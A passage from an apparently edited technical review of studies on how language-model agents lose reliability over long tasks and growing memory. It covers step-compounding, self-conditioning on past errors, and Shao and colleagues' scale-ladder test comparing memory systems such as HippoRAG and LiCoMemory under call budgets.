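| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

A high factor can also result from poor performance on longer tasks. A model that passed 94% of shorter tasks and 83% of longer ones would have a factor of about 2.5. If it passed only 70% of the longer ones, its factor would rise to 3.7. The factor also doesn't measure inconsistency between runs. An agent that always solved the same 83% of tasks and never solved the rest would be perfectly consistent between runs, but its variance across tasks would be the highest possible for an 83% average.

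The Meltdown Onset Point is meant to mark the step at which an agent loses its way. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. The authors record a meltdown when H first exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. With only five calls, H can take just a few values. It is 1.52 bits if the agent used three tools in the proportions 2, 2 and 1, and 1.92 bits if it used four tools, one of them twice. So the test detects an agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls.

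Varied tool calls could be a sign of confusion, but they could also come from an agent that searches the web, opens a page, runs a command and writes a file. An agent stuck repeating one call would have an entropy of zero, and the test would miss it. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had a "meltdown" in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, against 4% or less for the other models. The authors interpret this as strong models attempting ambitious strategies and failing. But they leave a comparison with human-labelled runs to future work, and without one it's at least as plausible that strong models use more varied tools.

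### Step count or context length

In September 2026 Mittal tried to separate the number of steps from the amount of text. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine small or older models, on four families of synthetic tasks:

- keeping track of several account balances
- following one variable through a series of assignments, with distractions
- applying a series of edits to a short piece of text
- following a hidden chain, with a tool call at each link to find the next

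A program checks every answer exactly. The sharpest declines, including Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 100% to 13%, came in the hidden-chain task, where no model passed more than a third of its 16-step runs. Mittal found that r^H fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than a straight line or a sudden threshold did. The comparison covered only those three shapes, so it doesn't exclude a failure rate that changes during the task. Some results don't fit any constant rate. Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate on hidden chains rose from 7% at 4 steps to 13% at 8 and 33% at 16, probably because there were few runs at each length.

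For the other three families, Mittal gave the same instructions in three ways. In the "natural" condition the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the "compressed" condition it took the same number of turns but kept only recent history and a record of the current state. In the "padded" condition it received every instruction in one prompt.

Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by about 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.67 with a single prompt. At these rates, an agent that completed 90% of two-step tasks would complete 61% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 36% with the shortened one. Success with the single prompt started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the decline is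 caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context.

The experiment doesn't show that. Shortening the history also removed information, including the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Without the earlier instructions, the model can't recalculate a wrong balance. Having less to read could still have helped, but by less than losing that information hurt. The single prompt doesn't settle the question either, because it also gets longer with each added instruction. The "padded" condition contains no padding, and no condition adds text while leaving both the steps and the useful information unchanged.

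Shortening the context can help or harm, depending on what is removed. On their running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when they kept only its most recent turns. The model needs only the latest total for that task, and the older turns mostly contain old mistakes. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to work in a computer terminal, reports a case where losing context did harm. In one training run, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of history summaries to fail, and the agent kept only a short fragment of the history. It repeated work it had already finished, its average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30, and more attempts ran out of time.

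Extra text can also make a model less reliable when the number of steps stays the same. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a task of 400 easy steps. At each step the model processed one record and wrote down how many records it had seen so far. It made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each step, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. The prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer than it was without the irrelevant text, so the kind of text or its position probably mattered more than its length. The experiment tested only one small model, which answered without reasoning first, but it shows that the number of steps cannot explain every decline.

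The best evidence for Mittal's position comes from *ProgramDistill* (2026), in which nine models made series of dependent repairs to web applications. Prompts grew as tasks went up to four repairs and hardly grew beyond that, but success kept falling. Among runs with similar average prompt sizes, success also fell as the number of repairs rose. The study didn't assign prompt sizes at random, and tasks with more repairs may be harder in other ways, but context length can't be the whole explanation for the decline.

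### Mittal's projection to 100 steps

Mittal estimates an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses it to project success at the lengths of well-known benchmarks, starting with 42% at 8 steps. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging over unequal tasks might explain the difference. If Mittal compounded the per-step reliability of each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results, the easiest combinations would account for nearly all of the success at long lengths.

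A hypothetical mix shows that this could work. Suppose per-step reliability is 99.95% in a quarter of the combinations, 95% in another quarter and 24% in the remaining half. The average is 0.61, and the projections come out within about a point of Mittal's:

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61^H | Hypothetical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 41% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 36% |
| 20 | 33% | under 0.01% | 34% |
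| 30 | 30% | under 0.01% | 30% |
| 100 | 24% | under 0.01% | 24% |

Other mixes would fit too. In this one, the 24% at 100 steps comes almost entirely from the quarter of combinations in which models hardly ever fail, so it is not the chance that a typical agent finishes a 100-step job. The projection also extends results from synthetic tasks to benchmarks such as GAIA and τ-bench using only step counts, although the steps in those benchmarks are quite different.

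### Old errors and new ones

Mittal reports that average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the failure rate rises during a task. That failure rate is the chance that an agent with no earlier mistakes makes one at a given step. Per-step accuracy differs because it also includes runs that have already gone wrong.

Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first mistake at each of 30 steps, and every answer after that mistake is wrong too. On average, 76% of its answers would be right over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten. That fall is steeper than the drop from 58% to 44% that Mittal found, though the agent's failure rate stays constant. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the drop can't show that their failure rate rose.

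Serval produced this effect on purpose by replacing the model's count at around step 100 with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time but writing a wrong count on every line. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each update separately. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

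To find out why, the researchers rewrote each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start. That part of the decline comes from the longer history, although the experiment can't separate the effect of more text from that of more turns, since both grow together. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Because the history length and turn number were unchanged, the errors themselves must have caused the additional decline. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a wrong answer is more likely to follow a text full of wrong answers.

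Self-conditioning also affected larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but got worse as the number of planted errors increased. Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate with a history of entirely wrong answers as with a correct one. The paper suggests two possible reasons: training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to imitate, and these models don't see their earlier reasoning, so they treat each turn more independently. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so this simple kind of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in the main experiment.

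It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning matters in real work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but so could the difficulty of the problems, since edits are more likely to fail on hard ones. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning because the agents kept repeating earlier mistakes, though an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

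Recovery may matter more than either kind of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a simple model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run at each later step. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 50% chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, about 77% survive. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases, so measuring only that rate would miss the difference.

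### Lengthening tasks that an agent can already do

When long tasks are unrelated to the short ones they are compared with, they may be harder for reasons other than length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reduces this problem by building long tasks out of short ones, either by inserting extra steps that no solution can skip or by joining several tasks into one. It tests GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In every domain, success dropped sharply after some number of extensions. The drop came very early on the web and later in operating systems and databases.

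Two features of the design would produce some of that drop by themselves. The web and operating-system tests started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. A task that it solves 70% of the time can be selected after a lucky success and then fail on the next run, even if it hasn't been lengthened. Joining tasks also compounds ordinary failures. An agent that solves each of five tasks 80% of the time, independently, will solve all five 33% of the time. Showing that length itself adds difficulty would require comparing the success rate on the joined tasks with the product of the success rates on fresh runs of the separate ones.

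The study also used a language model to label the causes of failure, and reports that faulty planning and forgotten instructions become dominant as tasks get longer. On a trial set of 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with one person's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and better than two people agreed with each other (0.61). Even accurate labels only describe what went wrong. If an agent ignores an instruction from 200 steps earlier, the label "forgetting" doesn't show whether the agent would have remembered it with the same number of steps but less text.

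### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so their absolute scores are out of date. Newer models still show a decline in later tests. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which simulates mobile apps, groups its tasks by the number of steps a human annotator found necessary. GPT-5.5 led on the shortest tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on the middle group and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest, where it solved only 33.33%.

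Some benchmarks meant to test long tasks may contain few of them. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish the amount of work in a terminal task from its depth, which is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command. They estimate depth by telling the agent it has a limited number of turns and finding the lowest limit at which it succeeds. Among automatically generated tasks that agents could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In many cases the agent could issue every command at once without reading any output. When agents took 6 to 10 turns on such a task, it was often out of habit, so plotting success against turns taken would be a poor measure of how well they handle dependent steps.

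The team then built 105 tasks that do require long sequences, most of them in six segments, with no limit on turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%. Among runs that reached a given segment, Claude passed it 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models, 74%. Over six segments, those rates become 47% and 16%. Huang and colleagues present this as consistent with compounding, but the result was guaranteed because their average is a geometric mean, and the geometric mean of six pass rates raised to the sixth power always equals their product. So the figures can't show whether the pass rate changes from one segment to the next.

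The harness can also change the rate of decline. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), agents write code that builds and runs three-dimensional scenes. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar drop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. When GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, its score fell less than any other agent's in the comparison.

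## May 2026: a test that adds irrelevant history and keeps the evidence fixed

The experiments on longer tasks varied what an agent had to do within a single job, but not what it had stored beforehand. A working assistant's stored history grows with every conversation, and in May 2026 Shao and colleagues released a protocol for testing the effect of that growth. They take a question that an agent can answer from a few stored conversations, add up to 400 other conversations to the history, and check whether the agent can still answer it.

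The test examines the common claim that a memory system scales, meaning that it will keep working as the history grows. Developers usually support this claim with fixed-snapshot accuracy, but a system that scores 80% with 50 stored sessions might score 79% or 40% with 400. Measuring how often the system finds the right session isn't enough either, because the agent can receive the right session and still answer wrongly, or search so many times that the answer comes too late to be useful.

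### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Researchers first studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the model reads everything at once. In Gregory Kamradt's 2023 "needle in a haystack" test, a model had to retrieve a short piece of information hidden in a long document. Other researchers found that models use information less well as the input gets longer. A memory test is harder in one respect, because the system receives the sessions one at a time and has to select what to store before it receives the question.

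*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark. Language models wrote its conversations by playing pairs of characters, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators corrected the results. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. The version described in *AMA* (2026) has ten conversations and 1,540 questions, 282 of which are "multi-hop", meaning the answer combines facts from different places.

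Developers typically build a memory from these conversations once and then ask all the questions. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares a new memory system with seven others in this way. This is a sensible way to find out which system makes better use of a given history, but it tests only one history size. At 16,000 tokens, a LoCoMo conversation is short enough that even the smallest agent Shao and colleagues tested could read it all in one go, without a memory system.

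The second benchmark, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has 500 questions about an adjustable history of chats between a user and an assistant. Some questions ask for a single detail. Others require the assistant to combine information from several sessions, work out dates, notice that a fact has changed, or admit that the user never mentioned something. The evidence is deliberately unobtrusive. For example, a user might mention buying a new car while asking for help with car insurance. Annotators marked where each piece of evidence appears.

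To build a history, Wu and colleagues sample unrelated sessions and shuffle the evidence sessions among them. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats about other aspects of a user's life, chosen so that they don't contradict the evidence. The other half come from two public collections of chats. The researchers then give every session a plausible date. The history can be any length, and the two standard sizes are about 50 sessions (115,000 tokens) and 500 sessions (1.5 million tokens).

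Wu and colleagues already had evidence that padding matters. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it read only the evidence sessions, and 60.6% when it read the 50-session history that contained them. Searching a memory instead of reading everything helped, but didn't remove the effect of size. With a simple searchable memory, the small model Mistral Nemo scored 64.0% on the 50-session histories and 55.4% on the 500-session ones. Shao and colleagues credit LongMemEval for the padding method. They added more history sizes, a log of how the agent searched, and a limit on how much searching is acceptable.

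### The procedure

For each question, the tester:

1. looks up which sessions contain the evidence
2. builds five histories, which all contain those sessions and differ in the number of irrelevant ones
3. runs the agent with each history and logs every call it makes to its memory
4. has the final answer marked and calculates the measures

The five histories form a scale ladder:

| Irrelevant sessions added | Average sessions in the history | Average tokens |
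|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 101.2 | 268,000 |
| 200 | 201.2 | 523,000 |
| 300 | 301.2 | 757,000 |
| 400 | 401.2 | 1.03 million |

The three main agents use the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The first two can read 32,768 tokens at a time and the largest 262,144, so from the second rung onwards the average history is too long for any of them and they have to search for the evidence.

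A memory call is a request that the agent itself makes to the memory system. If the system then searches a large index or follows hundreds of links before it replies, that still counts as one call. Each call returns the same number of items whichever memory system is in use, so that no system gains an advantage by simply showing the agent more. (The items can differ in length and in how much useful information they hold.)

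GPT-4o mini, another language model, marks the answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the log, so a long or clumsy search can't influence the mark. Wu and colleagues found that their own marker, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and uses a different prompt.

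Shao and colleagues report 2,000 LongMemEval questions at each size for their two main memory systems, although the benchmark contains 500. They report an average of 1.225 evidence sessions per question, so if every question has at least one, fewer than a quarter have more than one. Wu and colleagues report that most of their questions have more than one. The 2,000 therefore can't just be the standard 500 questions, and most of them seem to require finding one session among many. The LoCoMo set has 282 questions, which matches the benchmark's number of multi-hop questions. LoCoMo's ten conversations contain only about 270 sessions in total, so at least some of the 400 added sessions must be repeats or come from elsewhere.

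### What fixed evidence isolates

In ordinary use, a longer history also contains new facts, repetitions and corrections. An answer that was correct in January may be wrong in June because the user has moved house. On the scale ladder, the correct answer and the sessions that support it stay the same on every rung, so if success falls by more than chance would explain, the added sessions must be the cause. Mittal's experiment on task length had no equivalent condition.

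This identifies the cause but not the mechanism. The added sessions might push the evidence down the search results. They might also leave it in the results but lead the agent to quote something else or search for too long. Some memory systems summarise or merge what they store, and these might lose the evidence before anyone asks the question, even though the history that the tester supplies always contains it.

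A session counts as "irrelevant" here if nobody marked it as evidence for the question. The added sessions are complete conversations, and some may be on the same topic as the question. For a question about the user's new car, a chat about a sister's car would count as irrelevant, but a search for "car" would probably return it. This makes the test harder and more realistic than padding the history with random text would.

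The ladder leaves out the other ways in which a history changes as it grows. Shao and colleagues list four:

- duplicates, which give the agent several chances to find the same fact
- stale evidence, which was once true
- conflicting evidence, which the agent has to reconcile
- updated preferences, which change the correct answer

Some LongMemEval questions involve an updated fact, but the update is part of the fixed evidence, so it is the same on every rung. A system could therefore do well on the ladder and still tell users things that stopped being true months ago. Later tests in 2026 also changed the facts.

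### The four measures

For each run, R is the number of memory calls in the log, and C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The tester chooses a budget, B, the largest acceptable number of calls. Shao and colleagues mainly use B = 2 and repeat some of the analysis with 3 and 5.

**Budget-compliant reliability** is the share of runs that are both correct and within budget:

Pass@B = Pr(C = 1 and R ≤ B).

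Each question gets one attempt at each size, and B limits the searching within that attempt. Pass@B therefore doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same question, and it has little to do with pass@k or pass^k despite the notation.

**The 90th percentile of memory calls**, P90R, is the smallest number r such that at least 90% of runs made r calls or fewer:

P90R = min{r : Pr(R ≤ r) ≥ 0.9}.

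Shao and colleagues prefer this to the median because long searches tend to appear first on hard questions. The median can stay at one or two calls while a growing minority of runs keep searching without making progress.

**The failure split** separates runs that gave a wrong answer within the budget from runs that went over it:

p_wrong = Pr(C = 0 and R ≤ B)

p_exh = Pr(R > B).

Every run either gives a correct answer within budget, gives a wrong answer within budget, or goes over budget ("exh", for exhausted), so Pass@B + p_wrong + p_exh = 1. Runs that reach the right answer after too many calls count as exhausted, so ordinary accuracy is Pass@B plus the share of such runs.

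Separating over-budget failures from wrong answers within budget matters because they have different remedies. An agent that goes over budget may need a better rule for when to stop, or its owner may decide to allow more calls. Allowing more calls won't help an agent that confidently gives a wrong answer after one call. But the split doesn't identify the faulty part. A wrong answer within budget could come from poor search results, a model that misread good ones, or a marking error.

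**Breakdown onset** is the number of irrelevant sessions on the first rung where Pass@B is below a chosen threshold α:

s*(α) = the smallest tested N for which Pass@B < α.

Shao and colleagues set α at 70%, which they call a working threshold, not a universal standard. An agent that stays at or above 70% on every rung has an onset of "more than 400", and one that is below 70% even with nothing added has an onset of 0. The ladder has no rungs between 100 and 200 sessions, so if reliability falls steadily, an onset of 200 means it fell below 70% somewhere in that range.

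### Why the budget comes after the run

Shao and colleagues let each run finish, subject to a general limit on the number of steps, and check afterwards whether it stayed within a given budget, such as two calls. This lets them score the same set of runs at several budgets, so any difference between Pass@2 and Pass@5 comes from the scoring rule alone. If they had told the agent how many searches it had left, or cut it off, it might have searched differently or guessed sooner.

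Stopping runs early also disguises one kind of failure as another, as a side experiment shows. Some of the original runs with a memory system called LiCoMemory had a low step limit, and none of them made more than two memory calls. The researchers took every run that had made exactly two and repeated it with a limit of six steps. For Qwen3-8B that meant 4,485 of 10,000 runs. About 84% of the repeated runs went on to make more than two calls. Across all 10,000 runs, the outcomes changed as follows:

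| | Low step limit | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within two calls | 61.5% | 52.8% |
| Wrong within two calls | 38.5% | 9.6% |
| More than two calls | 0% | 37.7% |
| Correct answers in all | 61.5% | 63.2% |

Accuracy barely changed. The agent's main problem was that it didn't stop searching when it should have, but under the low limit it seemed to be answering badly after short searches.

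Pass@2 doesn't predict how an agent would perform under a real limit of two calls. An agent that knew about the limit might choose its searches more carefully, and one that didn't might be cut off before it finished. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the budget as a way to diagnose finished runs, not as a rule for deployment.

### Ten invented runs

Suppose an agent answers ten questions with 200 irrelevant sessions in its memory, and the logs show the following:

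| Run | Memory calls (R) | Answer | Outcome at B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | success |
| 2 | 1 | right | success |
| 3 | 2 | right | success |
| 4 | 1 | wrong | wrong within budget |
| 5 | 2 | right | success |
| 6 | 4 | right | over budget |
| 7 | 1 | right | success |
| 8 | 2 | wrong | wrong within budget |
| 9 | 6 | wrong | over budget |
| 10 | 2 | right | success |

Seven answers are right, so ordinary accuracy is 70%. Run 6 needed four calls to reach its right answer, so it doesn't count as a success under Pass@2, which leaves six successes, or 60%. Runs 4 and 8 make p_wrong 20%, and runs 6 and 9 make p_exh 20%. Pass@2, p_wrong and p_exh add up to 100%.

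Sorted, the runs' call counts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 6. Only eight of the ten runs (80%) made two calls or fewer, but nine (90%) made four or fewer, so P90R is 4. The median is 2, which doesn't reflect the two long searches.

With a budget of five calls, run 6 becomes a success and Pass@5 is 70%. Run 9 is still over budget.

Breakdown onset needs the other rungs of the ladder. Suppose the same ten questions give these results:

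| Irrelevant sessions | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@2 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

At a budget of two, reliability first falls below 70% at 200 sessions, so the onset is 200, even though reliability recovers to exactly 70% at 300. At a budget of five, the onset is 400. The agent behaved the same way in both cases, but reporting only "breakdown at 400 sessions" would make it look twice as durable as reporting only "breakdown at 200".

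Ten runs are far too few for a real test. Six successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%, so the dip at 200 could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the interval extends only about two percentage points on either side of the estimate.

### Flat, planar and hierarchical memory

The agent sees only part of the memory, through an interface that determines the kinds of request it can make and the kinds of item that come back. Shao and colleagues sort interfaces into three types, using categories from the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

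A flat memory is a collection of separate items with no links between them. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, keeps its notes in text files, and its documentation describes two tools it gives the model. One searches the notes by meaning, so it can find a relevant note even when the wording differs, and the other opens a particular file or range of lines. Adding to a flat memory takes little work. But according to the survey, repetition and noise build up as it grows, and the model may get back relevant items without information about how they relate.

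A planar memory links its items on a single level, for example in a tree or a graph. The closest example in the protocol is MemOS-Tree, which stores pieces of text as the nodes of a tree. The agent looks them up through a single kind of request. Links help when an answer depends on several related items, but building and searching them takes work.

Sources disagree on whether Mem0, the other system tested as planar, belongs in that group. Shao and colleagues call it planar, and in their set-up the agent searches it repeatedly before answering. The survey classes it as flat, as does *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), which puts only Mem0's graph version in the planar group. A result for Mem0 is therefore weak evidence about planar memories in general.

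A hierarchical memory has several linked levels, such as summaries above and original text below. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that places a graph of names and concepts over the stored passages. In its example, someone asks which Stanford professor works on Alzheimer's disease, but no single passage mentions both the university and the disease. A language model has already extracted the names and relations in each passage, so the graph links a Professor Thomas to Stanford through one passage and to Alzheimer's through another. The search starts at the nodes for "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" and spreads a score outwards along the links. Thomas receives part of the score from each node, which raises the ranking of passages that mention Thomas.

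All of this happens inside one memory call, so HippoRAG can connect facts from different passages without the agent having to search again. In the protocol, it makes only one call per question. It can't exceed a budget of two calls, so its Pass@2 equals its ordinary accuracy, and every failure counts as a wrong answer within budget.

LiCoMemory is also hierarchical, but the agent can call it repeatedly. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *LiCoMemory*, give it three levels: a summary of each session, a graph of the people and things mentioned, and the original dialogue. A search works down from the summaries to the text. The system ranks what it finds by similarity to the question, multiplied by a weight that shrinks with age:

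w = exp(−(d/m)^k),

where d is the item's age, m is the median age of the items retrieved, and k is a constant between 0 and 1.

This formula shows one way irrelevant sessions could do harm while the evidence stays the same. Suppose the evidence is 60 days old, a competing item is 20 days old, and k is 0.5. If the median age is 60 days, the evidence has 66% of the competitor's weight. If the added sessions bring more recent items into the results and the median falls to 20 days, the evidence has only 48%. It then has to match the question much more closely to rank first, even though neither item has changed.

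## What happened when irrelevant history was added

With only the evidence in memory, the model Qwen3-32B answered 82.6% of LongMemEval questions correctly within two memory calls using HippoRAG, and 78.6% using LiCoMemory. After Shao and colleagues added 400 irrelevant sessions, its score fell to 63.5% with HippoRAG but was almost unchanged, at 78.5%, with LiCoMemory. Someone choosing between the two systems from the first scores alone would have picked HippoRAG, which was 15 points behind once the irrelevant sessions were added.

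The team tested six memory systems with three sizes of Qwen3. The largest test covered HippoRAG and LiCoMemory, with 2,000 questions at each history size. The scores below are Pass@2, and the threshold for breakdown onset is 70%.

| Model | Memory system | Nothing added | 400 sessions added | Breakdown onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HippoRAG | 78.2% | 58.2% | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiCoMemory | 53.5% | 52.2% | 0 |
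| Qwen3-32B | HippoRAG | 82.6% | 63.5% | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiCoMemory | 78.6% | 78.5% | over 400 |
| Qwen3-235B | HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% | 300 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% | over 400 |

Sampling error of about two points either way is too small to explain the reversal for Qwen3-32B or the similar one for Qwen3-235B. But HippoRAG's early lead with Qwen3-32B may be due in large part to the two-call budget. With 400 sessions added, raising the budget to five calls raises LiCoMemory's score from 78.5% to 81.5%. If the extra calls help LiCoMemory as much with no sessions added, it would start almost level with HippoRAG on plain correctness.

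### Most of the loss came early

HippoRAG with Qwen3-32B fell below 70% at 100 added sessions, the first increase tested. By then it had lost more than 12 of the 19 points it would lose by 400 sessions, and LiCoMemory, which stayed above 70% throughout, had overtaken it. A single test at 100 sessions would therefore have ranked the two systems in the same order as at 400, while a test with almost nothing in memory would have put HippoRAG ahead.

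The order changed somewhere between 0 and 100 sessions, but these results can't show where because no sizes in between were tested. LongMemEval's standard short history, at about 50 sessions, falls in that range, and so would many people's first weeks with an assistant. Testing smaller steps is practical. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), which studies when an assistant should bring up a stored memory unasked, tests nine store sizes, doubling each time from 8 user messages to 2,048. Six of the nine are smaller than 100 LongMemEval sessions.

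The onset of 300 for HippoRAG with Qwen3-235B is uncertain, because its final score of 68.8% is close enough to the 70% threshold that a different sample of questions could have put it above.

Shao and colleagues suggest that HippoRAG became less reliable because the added sessions compete with the evidence for places in the search results, which are limited to 12 for the graph-based systems. That's plausible, but they didn't check whether the evidence was among the 12, so in some runs the model may have received it and misread it. The comparison also favors LiCoMemory, which can make two calls within the budget while HippoRAG can make only one, so it can show the model up to twice as many items.

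### How the budget changes the choice

With Qwen3-8B, the better system at 400 added sessions depends on how many calls the user will accept:

| Budget | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calls | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 calls | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| 5 calls | 58.2% | 63.1% |

When only correctness is counted, LiCoMemory beats HippoRAG 63.1% to 58.2%, but at two calls it trails by six points. Nearly all of the difference comes from runs that needed four or five calls. On these figures, LiCoMemory is the better choice for users who can wait for those searches, and HippoRAG for those who need a quick reply.

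The two-call result depends on the harness's step limit, though. Under the original low limit, Qwen3-8B with LiCoMemory answered correctly within two calls 61.5% of the time, averaged over all history sizes. Its two-call score hardly changes with history size, so under that limit it would probably have beaten HippoRAG at 400 sessions as well. Anyone whose agent can make only two calls should test it with that limit enforced.

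The step limit matters much less for the larger models. Lifting it changed LiCoMemory's average Pass@2 from 80.0% to 78.2% with Qwen3-32B and by less than 0.1 percentage points with Qwen3-235B. The reversal between LiCoMemory and HippoRAG occurs with or without the limit.

### Curves that mislead on their own

LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B lost only 1.3 points as history was added, while HippoRAG lost 20. But LiCoMemory scored below 70% even with no added sessions, and at 400 sessions it still trailed HippoRAG at two calls. It failed mostly because it kept searching. At 400 sessions, 38.6% of its runs went over budget, and only 9.2% gave a wrong answer within budget.

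Scores for Llama 3.1, an older model family that the team also tested, changed even less. The 70B version scored 46.9% both with nothing added and with 300 sessions added, while the 8B version went from 4.9% to 4.7%. The 8B version made more than two calls in 95.1% of runs when its memory held only the evidence. Its small drop in score is not evidence of reliability, because it failed nearly every question from the start and its score had little room to fall.

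Two systems can also have nearly the same scores but fail for different reasons. With Qwen3-32B, MemOS-text (a flat store of text from the makers of MemOS-Tree) fell from 41.6% to 2.8%, and MemOS-Tree fell from 42.0% to 2.4%. At 400 sessions, MemOS-text went over budget in 69.0% of runs. MemOS-Tree went over budget in only 4.4%, but gave a wrong answer within the budget in 93.2%.

Raising the budget to six calls leaves MemOS-Tree at 2.4%, because the agent has nearly always stopped by then. A larger budget could help MemOS-text, but how much depends on how many of the long searches ended in a right answer.

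### What a larger model improves

Qwen3-235B is the largest model in the study. These are its results with all six systems:

| Memory system | Pass@2, nothing added | Pass@2, 400 added | Over budget, 400 added | Wrong within budget, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCoMemory | 81.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 17.9% |
| OpenClaw | 74.0% | 69.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| HippoRAG | 84.8% | 68.8% | 0% | 31.2% |
| MemOS-Tree | 68.4% | 26.6% | 57.4% | 16.0% |
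| Mem0 | 23.2% | 16.8% | 79.2% | 4.0% |
| MemOS-text | 39.0% | 14.2% | 79.6% | 6.2% |

A larger model helped most with LiCoMemory, where the score at 400 sessions rose from 52.2% with Qwen3-8B to 78.5% with Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B added less than two points more but shortened searches. The 90th percentile of memory calls was 5 with Qwen3-8B, 4 with Qwen3-32B and 2 with Qwen3-235B. In one matched example at 400 sessions, the weaker model kept rewording its search until it was over budget, while the stronger one answered after a single useful result.

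Qwen3-235B, the largest model, seems to have gained mainly by stopping sooner, and its shorter searches didn't produce more right answers. From Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-235B, the share of runs over budget fell from 15.7% to 2.0%, but the share that gave a wrong answer within the budget rose from 5.8% to 17.9%. With a budget of five calls, Qwen3-32B scored 81.5% and Qwen3-235B 80.9%.

With HippoRAG, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored highest with both the least and the most history, but still lost 16 points. With MemOS-Tree, it was the only one of the three models to keep a meaningful share of its score (26.6%, against 2.4% and 1.6%), and a budget of six calls would have raised that to 37.8%. With Mem0, a larger model mostly changed how the agent failed. At 400 sessions, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer within two calls in 85.6% of runs, whereas Qwen3-32B went over budget in 83.6%. When memory held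 only the evidence, Qwen3-235B scored lower with Mem0 than Qwen3-32B did (23.2% against 37.6%).

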